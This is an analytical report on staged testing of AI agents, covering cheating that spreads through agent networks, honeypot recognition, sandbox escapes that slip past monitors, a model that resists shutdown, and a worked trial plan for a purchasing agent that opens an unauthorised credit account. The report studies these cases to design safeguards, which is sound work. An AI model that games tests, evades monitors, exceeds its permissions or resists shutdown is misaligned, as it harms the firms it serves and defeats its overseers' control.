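One patient's blood pressure pill doesn't change another patient's blood pressure, so researchers can treat each patient as a separate observation. Agents that work together don't fit this assumption, as Reid and colleagues illustrated with their invented retailer.

Vaid tested this in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent spent five rounds on one programming problem with a faulty test, and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. In some networks the honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test.

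Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings kept the share to 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem, so in this experiment the cheating did not carry over to a new task.

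The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate how much agents copied one another. All the agents in a network had the same problem, and if some problems are easier to cheat on, cheaters will have cheating neighbours even without copying. Vaid's smaller experiments avoid this difficulty because Vaid decided what each agent saw. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% when the record included one accepted cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it rose from 17% to 58%. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

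Catching cheats gave only partial protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt, so a firm that stops a misbehaving copy of its booking agent should also remove that copy's work from anything the other copies can read.

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with effects that pass between people. Vaccinated people are less likely to infect their neighbours, so if researchers vaccinate a random half of a street, the other half gets some protection and the vaccine looks less effective than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole groups. In a typhoid trial in Kolkata, published in 2009, Dipika Sur and colleagues divided part of the city into 80 areas and offered the typhoid vaccine in 40 and a hepatitis A vaccine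 in the rest. People who got the typhoid vaccine had 61% less typhoid than people who got the other vaccine. Unvaccinated people in the typhoid vaccine areas had 44% less typhoid than unvaccinated people in the other areas. A comparison within each area would have missed this benefit to the unvaccinated.

A firm can do the same with teams of agents. To test whether a new instruction reduces cheating, it should give the instruction to every agent in some teams and to none in others. This reduces the effective sample size, because agents in a team resemble one another. Vaid's 12 networks contained 2,292 agents that were free to choose, but for a comparison between kinds of network they are closer to 12 observations. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly shuffled links and 26% in tightly clustered ones, but Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

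The teams also have to be separate. Villages are some distance apart, but agents in different teams may share a file store, and OpenAI's agents used one to post messages to each other. Before relying on a group trial, the firm should put a harmless marker in one team's files and check whether it turns up in another's.

Even a sound group trial applies only to groups of the size it tested. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers and use them to start more agents. Let *p*(*N*) be the chance that *N* agents working together succeed in an attempt, *κ* the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and *μ* the share of agents lost during each attempt, for instance because someone finds them and shuts them down. On average, the population grows if

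*κ* × *p*(*N*) > *μ*.

If *κ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 10%, the break-even chance of success is 20%. Ten agents that succeed 5% of the time will then shrink in number, while 1,000 agents that succeed 30% of the time because they can divide the work will grow in number, even though no single agent has become more capable. Similarly, a threshold gene drive dies out when it is rare and spreads when it is common.

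Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and it leaves out factors that could help defenders. For example, it assumes that large groups lose the same share of their members as small ones, though a large group is probably easier to notice. The theory's practical suggestion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A trial of ten agents that found no problems would not be enough to approve 1,000, so developers would gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment and measure how their combined hacking ability grows. They would then estimate the size at which the group could sustain itself, and repeat the process for each new model.

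### The argument from opportunity

Crawley and Tanaka's point about numbers applies more generally. An agent's conduct depends partly on what it can do, which early stages deliberately limit. Without a payment card, an agent that would never misuse one behaves the same as an agent that would misuse it at the first chance, so testers can't use good conduct at that stage to distinguish them.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a one in ten chance that its booking agent would misuse a card. It runs the agent for a month with permission only to propose flights, and nothing goes wrong. An agent that would misuse a card could have produced the same record as one that wouldn't, so the firm should still put the chance at one in ten, whether the agent proposed 200 flights or 200,000. The firm gets its first real evidence only when it gives the agent the card, which also exposes it to the risk.

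An agent that isn't plotting anything may still take a harmful route to finish its task, and that route may open up only when the agent gets a new permission. The simulated attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues studied offer some evidence for this. Some models held back mainly because of practical obstacles, which suggests that they would attack more often where it was easier. Among OpenAI's models, attempts became more common as the models became more capable. Anthropic's newest models are an exception, though they may have recognised the test.

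A worse possibility is that the agent does behave strategically. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis, describes a model that seems cooperative in testing but, once in use, collects passwords and resists being shut down. Such an agent would behave well at each gate to gain wider permissions, so a longer record of good conduct would not be reassuring.

One reply is that the firm can create the opportunity early, by giving the agent a card that looks real but can't pay for anything and watching what it does. This answers the argument if the agent believes the card is real. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the honeypots in a larger set, then cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. One ordinary task is thin evidence, but the result fits better with the model having learned to spot honeypots than with its having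 stopped cheating. Honeypots will probably work best when they are dull, rare and mixed in with real jobs.

Another reply is that small matters reveal an agent's dispositions. An agent that ignores a 50-euro limit or reports a cancellation it never made is unlikely to become scrupulous with 5,000 euros. This argument seems right for bad conduct but much weaker for good conduct. Vaid's agents cheated on one problem and then, in the network experiment, not at all on the next, so honesty on one task doesn't guarantee honesty on another. An early stage can therefore give good reasons to fail an agent but weaker reasons to pass it.

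Banks face the same problem when they promote a clerk. They can't know how someone who has handled small sums will behave with large ones, yet promotion on a good record works tolerably well. This is partly because a dishonest clerk risks prison, which has no clear equivalent for an agent. Banks also promote one clerk at a time, whereas if the firm gives its agent a card, all 500 copies may get one, and they share any fault the model has.

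Anthropic relies on several lines of defence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from unknown misalignment appearing only in some contexts is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from it. If that is right, the company doesn't need early conduct to predict later conduct perfectly. But the report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Either would weaken several of these defences at once.

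The best reply is that a stage can be worthwhile even if the previous stage revealed nothing about how the agent would behave in it, as long as the worst likely result is small enough to accept. If the firm raises the booking agent's limit from 50 euros to 200 and the agent wastes the money, the firm loses 200 euros per trip and learns something. This works for spending limits, and for permissions that the firm can first grant to one copy for an hour. It doesn't work for an action that is very harmful the first time, such as sending a faulty update to a million computers. The argument from opportunity still applies to those actions, and no amount of good behaviour at earlier stages justifies granting the permission without a barrier that would hold if the agent misused it.

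### People who never agreed

Patients in a drug trial learn about the risks, sign a consent form and can leave when they like, and some may get better. Neighbours of a crop trial aren't asked for individual consent. Their government decides for them, though in the European Union it must consult the public first. They can object before planting starts and vote against the officials afterwards, which gives them some say, but less than personal consent would. A village can agree to a release of modified mosquitoes in much the same way, but villagers who disagree can't opt out of exposure to them.

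These arrangements depend on knowing roughly who is at risk. Nobody could have listed these people before AISI's July test, because the agents chose whom to contact during the test. The maintainer who refused the malicious code helped protect the public in an experiment they knew nothing about. AISI notified the people its agents had contacted, and Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four earlier incidents in its own tests. Such notice lets people check their systems and change their passwords, but it comes too late for them to refuse to take part.

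Requiring consent for every contact would go too far. A polite email from the booking agent poses about the same risk to a hotel clerk as any other email. American rules for medical research similarly let an ethics board waive consent for some studies if the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise.

People may object even when the physical risk is small. In 2024 and 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum to see whether they changed people's minds. Some were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators complained that nobody had agreed to take part, and the researchers decided not to publish. The researchers hadn't asked for consent because they thought asking would spoil the experiment, and a company testing an agent on strangers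 could make the same excuse.

The firm could start with outsiders who have agreed to take part, such as ten hotels that accept bookings from a test agent. Later, when the agent writes to hotels that haven't agreed, the firm could include in each message a notice that an AI agent sent it and the phone number of a person who can stop the agent. This could make the test recognisable, because the agent will read any reply that mentions the trial. Where the two aims conflict, informing the hotel should come first, because the firm can look for its evidence elsewhere and the hotel gets nothing from the test.

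### Which devices still work

Most of the methods borrowed from other fields depend in some way on people noticing what an agent does, and this is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

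One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read it. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. In another test, a monitor saw only an agent's actions, not its reasoning, while the agent tried to escape a simulated sandbox. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so if refusals were equally common in that sandbox, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

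Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that containment can't work if nobody can detect a loss of control. That goes slightly too far, since a computer with no network connection stays disconnected even if nobody is watching it. But most useful agents need some connection, and the barrier's effectiveness then depends on how well testers know what crosses it. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts because the company didn't know those runs had internet access.

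| Device | Does it carry over? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | Hold as a limit on harm, but fail as a forecast of conduct with new permissions | Each stage must risk only losses that the testers can make good, and every new permission starts at the lowest exposure |
| Stopping rules | Hold on a condition | Software must apply them at once, using records the agent can't alter; they come too late for a single irreversible act |
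| Monitoring committee | Holds | Its independence from the developer doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, though it still needs full records and the power to recommend a halt |
| Containment | Holds on a condition | The barrier must withstand an agent that is trying to get out; it can't protect strangers whom the task requires the agent to contact |
| Confinement | Holds on a condition, but fails for open-weight models | The model must run only on the developer's servers, and the agent must be unable to get other keys or recruit other agents |
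| Surveillance | Holds on a condition that is getting harder to meet | Monitors must check actions and outsiders' records as well as the agent's reasoning, and testers must plant violations to measure how many the monitors miss |

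## A worked trial plan for an AI agent

Several groups have published stages for testing agents, but most don't specify how much evidence an agent needs to advance to the next stage or who can refuse to let it advance.

### What the published schemes leave open

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simple simulations, tests in a realistic sandbox, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full use with monitoring. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, propose three tiers of release gates. At Tier 0 the developer replays past incidents, and the agent must not repeat any serious one. At Tier 1 the agent faces simulations and staged attacks, and catastrophic events must occur in fewer than, for example, 0.1% of runs. Tier 2 is shadow mode or a "canary" release to a few users, with an automatic return to the previous version if the agent breaks a rule.

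Other schemes focus on autonomy. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) sets out stages from agents that only advise people to agents that act alone within set rules, and makes each promotion depend on demonstrated reliability. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which covers laboratory robots and other physical agents, proposes that testers set stop conditions in advance, then deliberately cause faults, such as conflicting sensor readings, before letting a machine run unattended for longer. It also warns against rating agents on a single autonomy scale, since one system may plan new experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another runs a fixed protocol all night.

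Policy discussions in 2026 have also used the term "validated deployment" for the principle that the evidence required for release should depend on how independently an agent acts, how sensitive its work is and how much it can do. Under this principle, developers build the tests, outside evaluators check the results, and the organisation that wants to use the agent sets the criteria it must meet.

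Reid and colleagues give no numbers because they think acceptable risk depends on the organisation. Qi and colleagues offer 0.1% as an example but don't say how many runs it takes to show a risk that low. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 3,000 independent runs without a catastrophe. Neither scheme names anyone who can refuse. The medical scheme from Xu and colleagues comes closer. It requires acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners and a way to roll back at every step, but none of those owners has to come from outside.

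In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research ranked the most important work still to do. They placed permission frameworks for agents third and a risk management framework for agents tenth. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

### A purchasing agent

This plan is an illustration, not an adopted standard. It is for an agent that buys office supplies for a firm. The agent reads the firm's purchasing email, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays.

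The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give a hypothetical example of how such an agent could go wrong. A firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

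An agent can also lose money without any attacker. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models later made the shop profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal trouble. The developer's own office is a sensible first site because the people who might cheat the agent work for the company that bears the loss.

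In the table, a task is one order, from request to delivery. "Clean" means with no cases of the harm in the fourth column.

| Stage | Exposure limit | Evidence needed to enter | Main harm counted | Clean tasks needed to leave | Stopping rule | Who lets it leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated simulation | No network connection; invented suppliers and money | Proof that the barrier holds and that every task has an honest solution | Any attempt to break a purchasing rule | 7,500 runs, to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Any traffic leaving the simulation | The developer's head of safety, who doesn't report to the product team |
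| 2. Shadow mode | Copies of purchasing email at 10 firms; the agent sends and pays nothing | A clean stage 1, with tests that caught a deliberately faulty agent | Proposed orders that break the firm's rules | 1,490 orders, to rule out 1 in 200 | Any message or payment that gets out | A monitoring committee independent of the developer |
| 3. Approved actions | 20 consenting firms; a person approves every message and payment | A clean stage 2; a tested off switch | Unauthorised actions the agent proposes, even if a person blocks them | 5,940 orders, to rule out 1 in 500 | Any action that bypasses the approver | The committee; any firm can also withdraw |
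| 4. Independent action | 600 firms; two orders a day each; €200 an order from a prepaid account | A clean stage 3; a measured rate at which monitors catch planted violations | Unauthorised payments or commitments | 59,400 orders, to rule out 1 in 10,000 | One such payment or commitment anywhere | The committee and the bank that holds the accounts |
| 5. Open release | Firms join in monthly batches; each sets its own cap; permission lapses after a year | A clean stage 4, including six weeks of waiting for late invoices | Serious losses to firms or outsiders | No exit; 5.94 million orders would rule out 1 in a million | The stage 4 rule, plus a running test for smaller errors | The committee and the bank, at each yearly renewal |

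The plan includes the bank because no law gives a regulator a veto over such an agent, but a contract can provide one. If the bank agrees to lift the spending cap only with the committee's written approval, the developer can't overrule the committee by itself.

Stage 4 conflicts with some official advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under Singapore's framework, a person should approve irreversible actions such as payments, Fintech News Singapore reports. The plan allows small payments without approval because the firms can afford to lose them, but a person must still approve any new supplier or change of bank details. If every copy wasted its whole allowance on the same day, the 600 firms would lose €240,000 between them. The developer therefore starts stage 4 with one firm for a week, then 20 firms for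 another week, and those orders don't count towards the 59,400.

### Where the task numbers come from

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-event bound to AI tests. To keep the chance of passing an agent with a 1% harm rate below 5%, testers need 299 trials with no harm. They need 2,995 for a harm rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. These figures assume independent trials, so the plan multiplies them by the design effect to account for correlation between trials.

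For stage 1, the correction depends on how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found intraclass correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on a benchmark of multi-step tasks. They measured correct answers, not harm, but their figures are a better starting point than a guess. At a correlation of 0.5, four runs of a scenario count as 1.6 independent runs, so the bound requires 7,500 runs (four on each of 1,875 scenarios) instead of 3,000 independent ones. If the 7,500 runs were spread over 75 scenarios, they would count as about 150 independent runs and rule out only harm rates above one in 50.

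Asking one AI model to grade each run many times wouldn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

From stage 2 onwards, the tasks are real orders and the clusters are firms. Two orders from one firm differ more than two runs of one scenario, so the assumed correlation is 0.01. At that correlation, a firm's orders count as at most 100 independent orders, however many it places. The 20 firms in stage 3 therefore count as at most 2,000, which is too few to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. The stage 3 target is instead one in 500, which takes 1,500 independent orders. Each firm must place 297 actual orders to reach that total. Stage 4 needs 30,000 independent orders, which 300 firms could not supply but 600 firms could,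 with 99 actual orders each.

The assumed correlation matters a great deal. If it were 0.05, the 20 firms would count as at most 400 independent orders, and the trial could rule out only error rates above about one in 130. Kaur also cautions that the design effect is a rough correction here, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own error rate. Under that model, with a correlation of 0.01, stage 4 would require about 39,000 orders instead of 59,400, so the table's figure is conservative.

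The limit is looser at stage 2 than at stage 1 because stage 2 mainly checks how well the simulation predicts the agent's behavior on real email. If the failure rate on real email is up to five times the rate in simulation, an agent that passed stage 1 at one in 1,000 should stay within the stage 2 limit of one in 200.

Approvers will also miss some bad orders. If each order at stage 3 needs four approvals of two minutes each, the approvals will take 792 hours in total, and people who approve nearly everything soon stop reading. The developer should plant bad orders and count how many the approvers catch. If they miss a fifth, the stage needs 1,875 independent orders instead of 1,500. That is so close to the 20 firms' ceiling of 2,000 that they would have to place 29,700 orders to reach it, whereas 30 firms would have to place only 4,950.

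Kaur calls the deliberately faulty agent in the second row a positive control. If the tests can't catch an agent that the developer built to break the rules, a clean result from them is worthless. Skilled attackers can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of bad agents and 10% of good ones. One failed campaign by the team then cuts the odds that the agent is bad by a factor of nine. About 4,400 ordinary test prompts would give the same amount of evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. Kaur warns against counting the hundred attempts within a campaign as a hundred trials, since each attempt builds on the last.

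The 5% standard is a convention, and Kaur shows how to replace it with one that reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should require about 92,000 independent clean tasks, three times as many as this plan does.

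### Updates, detection and the off switch

Any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or how it stores memories creates a new version. The new version repeats stage 1 and then runs in shadow mode beside the old one for two weeks. If it passes and has no new permissions, it takes over at the old version's stage, first at one firm, then at 20, then at all of them. Its count of clean orders restarts from zero. A version with a new permission goes back to stage 3. The developer can reduce the agent's permissions at any time without new evidence, so it can respond to an urgent security problem without waiting for a committee.

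Ordinary benchmark scores can't replace this. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), it takes about nine full runs of a benchmark per agent to detect a change of two percentage points, and about 36 to detect a change of one. A new version that made unauthorised payments in one order out of 1,000 would look the same in these scores as an old version that made them in one out of 10,000.

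To detect actions outside the site, the developer records all traffic from the agent's machines, including traffic to unlisted addresses. Each night, software compares the agent's log with the bank's records and the suppliers' order confirmations, because an attacker who controls the agent can make the agent's log look normal. The developer also sets up a few decoys that no real order would lead to, such as a fake wholesaler's website.

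The model runs only on the developer's servers, and each copy's access key expires every hour. The developer, the firm and the chair of the committee can each revoke a key immediately, through a system the agent can't reach. Staff test this every week by switching off a copy without warning and timing how long it takes to stop. A separate system keeps a list of each copy's open orders so a person can work through them after a shutdown.

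From stage 3, every message from the agent states that an AI agent on trial wrote it, names the firm, and gives a telephone number for someone who can stop the agent. Suppliers can cancel an order for free for 30 days, and the developer pays their costs if the agent made a mistake. If the agent contacts someone it had no permission to contact, the developer tells that person within a day what happened and what information the agent held about them.

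### An unauthorised account

Suppose stage 4 has been running at all 600 firms for 22 working days, with about 26,400 clean orders. The next day, an accounting firm runs out of toner, and both of its approved suppliers are out of stock. The agent finds a third supplier, applies in the firm's name for an account with 30 days' credit, and orders €180 of toner. The spending cap doesn't stop it, because no money has left the prepaid account.

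Eleven minutes later, the supplier's automatic welcome email arrives. The mail system detects that the sender isn't on the approved list and that the email confirms an account, which triggers the stopping rule. Software revokes the keys of all 600 copies, not just the one that opened the account, because they share a model and may share the fault. Employees at each firm take over the open orders. If the mail system had missed the email, someone at the supplier might have called the number in the order. If no one had called, the invoice would have arrived about a month later, while stage 4 was still running.

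The committee, not the engineer on call, decides whether to restart the trial. The plan assigns the decision this way because, in the OpenAI incident, on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop, and two weeks later its agents broke into Hugging Face. The developer tells the firm and the supplier the same day, and the supplier closes the account. Within 24 hours the committee has the logs of all 600 copies. It finds two more that began similar applications but abandoned them when the form required a signature.

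The committee also finds out why stage 3 did not reveal the problem. When stock ran out during that stage, the people approving orders opened new accounts themselves, so the agent never had to deal with a shortage alone. Reid and colleagues warn that close oversight can hide faults, as it did here.

The committee keeps the trial halted, though the developer might reasonably object that only €180 of toner is involved and that a clearer instruction would fix the problem. An agent that can open a credit account for €180 could open one for €50,000, and the cap would not stop that either. The developer then blocks the agent from submitting forms to unlisted suppliers and rewrites its instructions, which creates a new version of the agent.

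*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends turning every such incident into a permanent test, which the agent passes only if it succeeds in all of a set number of replays. If the fault recurs in one run out of ten, ten replays have a 35% chance of missing it. The developer therefore replays the shortage 299 times with simulated suppliers, enough to rule out a recurrence rate above 1% with 95% confidence if every replay succeeds. These replays cover only one shortage at one firm, so testers also write a few hundred new scenarios in which the approved suppliers can't deliver, and add them to stage 1.

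The new version repeats stage 1 and the two weeks in shadow mode. It then repeats all of stage 3 because the original stage 3 never tested shortages, although the update rule wouldn't require this repeat. This time the approvers let the agent propose its own solution before they step in.

Stage 4 starts again from zero, with a stricter standard. A bad agent had a 5% chance of passing the first time by luck, and a second attempt on the same terms would give it another 5%, so the committee allows only a 1% chance this time. That requires about 46,000 independent orders, which means 85,000 actual orders at 1,000 firms.

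### What would still get through

Stage 4 rules out only rates of unauthorised payments or commitments above one in 10,000. If 60,000 firms then joined at once and each placed ten orders a day, they would reach the 5.94 million orders in the last row of the table within two weeks. At a rate of one in 10,000, about 600 of those orders would involve an unauthorised payment or commitment. Adding firms in monthly batches lets the committee stop earlier, but some firms will still be the first to encounter each rare fault.

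The calculation also treats the 600 firms as independent, though they all use the same model. A new kind of fraudulent invoice might appear after the trial and fool every copy in the same week, a risk that more clean orders during the trial would not reveal.

The plan also wouldn't catch an agent that behaves well because it recognises a test, or one that would misbehave only with a permission it doesn't yet have. The cap on each order limits what such an agent can take during stage 4, but that protection ends once a firm raises its own cap to €20,000. The bank should therefore require a person's approval above some fixed amount, even in open release.

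Some harms would never appear in the table's fourth column. Suppose the agent tends to choose suppliers whose websites it can read easily. Every order would follow the rules, while small local shops with poor websites gradually lost customers. To notice this, the developer would have to think to compare the suppliers of firms that use the agent with those of firms still waiting for it.

### What it would cost in time

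| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Stage 1, mostly writing scenarios | 8 |
| Stage 2 | 4 |
| Stage 3, with six weeks' wait for late invoices | 12 |
| Stage 4, with the two-week start and the same wait | 18 |
| Four reviews of two weeks each | 8 |
| Total | 50 |

The toner incident would add about nine months. Even an agent ten times better than stage 4 requires, with one unauthorised commitment per 100,000 orders, has roughly a one in four chance of making at least one during the stage and having to start again.

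A year, though quick for a drug, is very slow for an AI model. A developer that adopted a new model every month or two would never finish stage 4, because each update resets the count. To finish, it would have to keep one version in the trial for months while competitors sold newer ones. The delay would hurt sales, and it might also reduce safety if the models the developer could have used instead are better at resisting fraud.

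The developer could save time by recruiting more firms. With 1,200 firms instead of 600, each would need only about 33 orders at stage 4, and the full run would take three and a half weeks instead of ten. The time saved is limited, though, because the invoices would still take six weeks to arrive.
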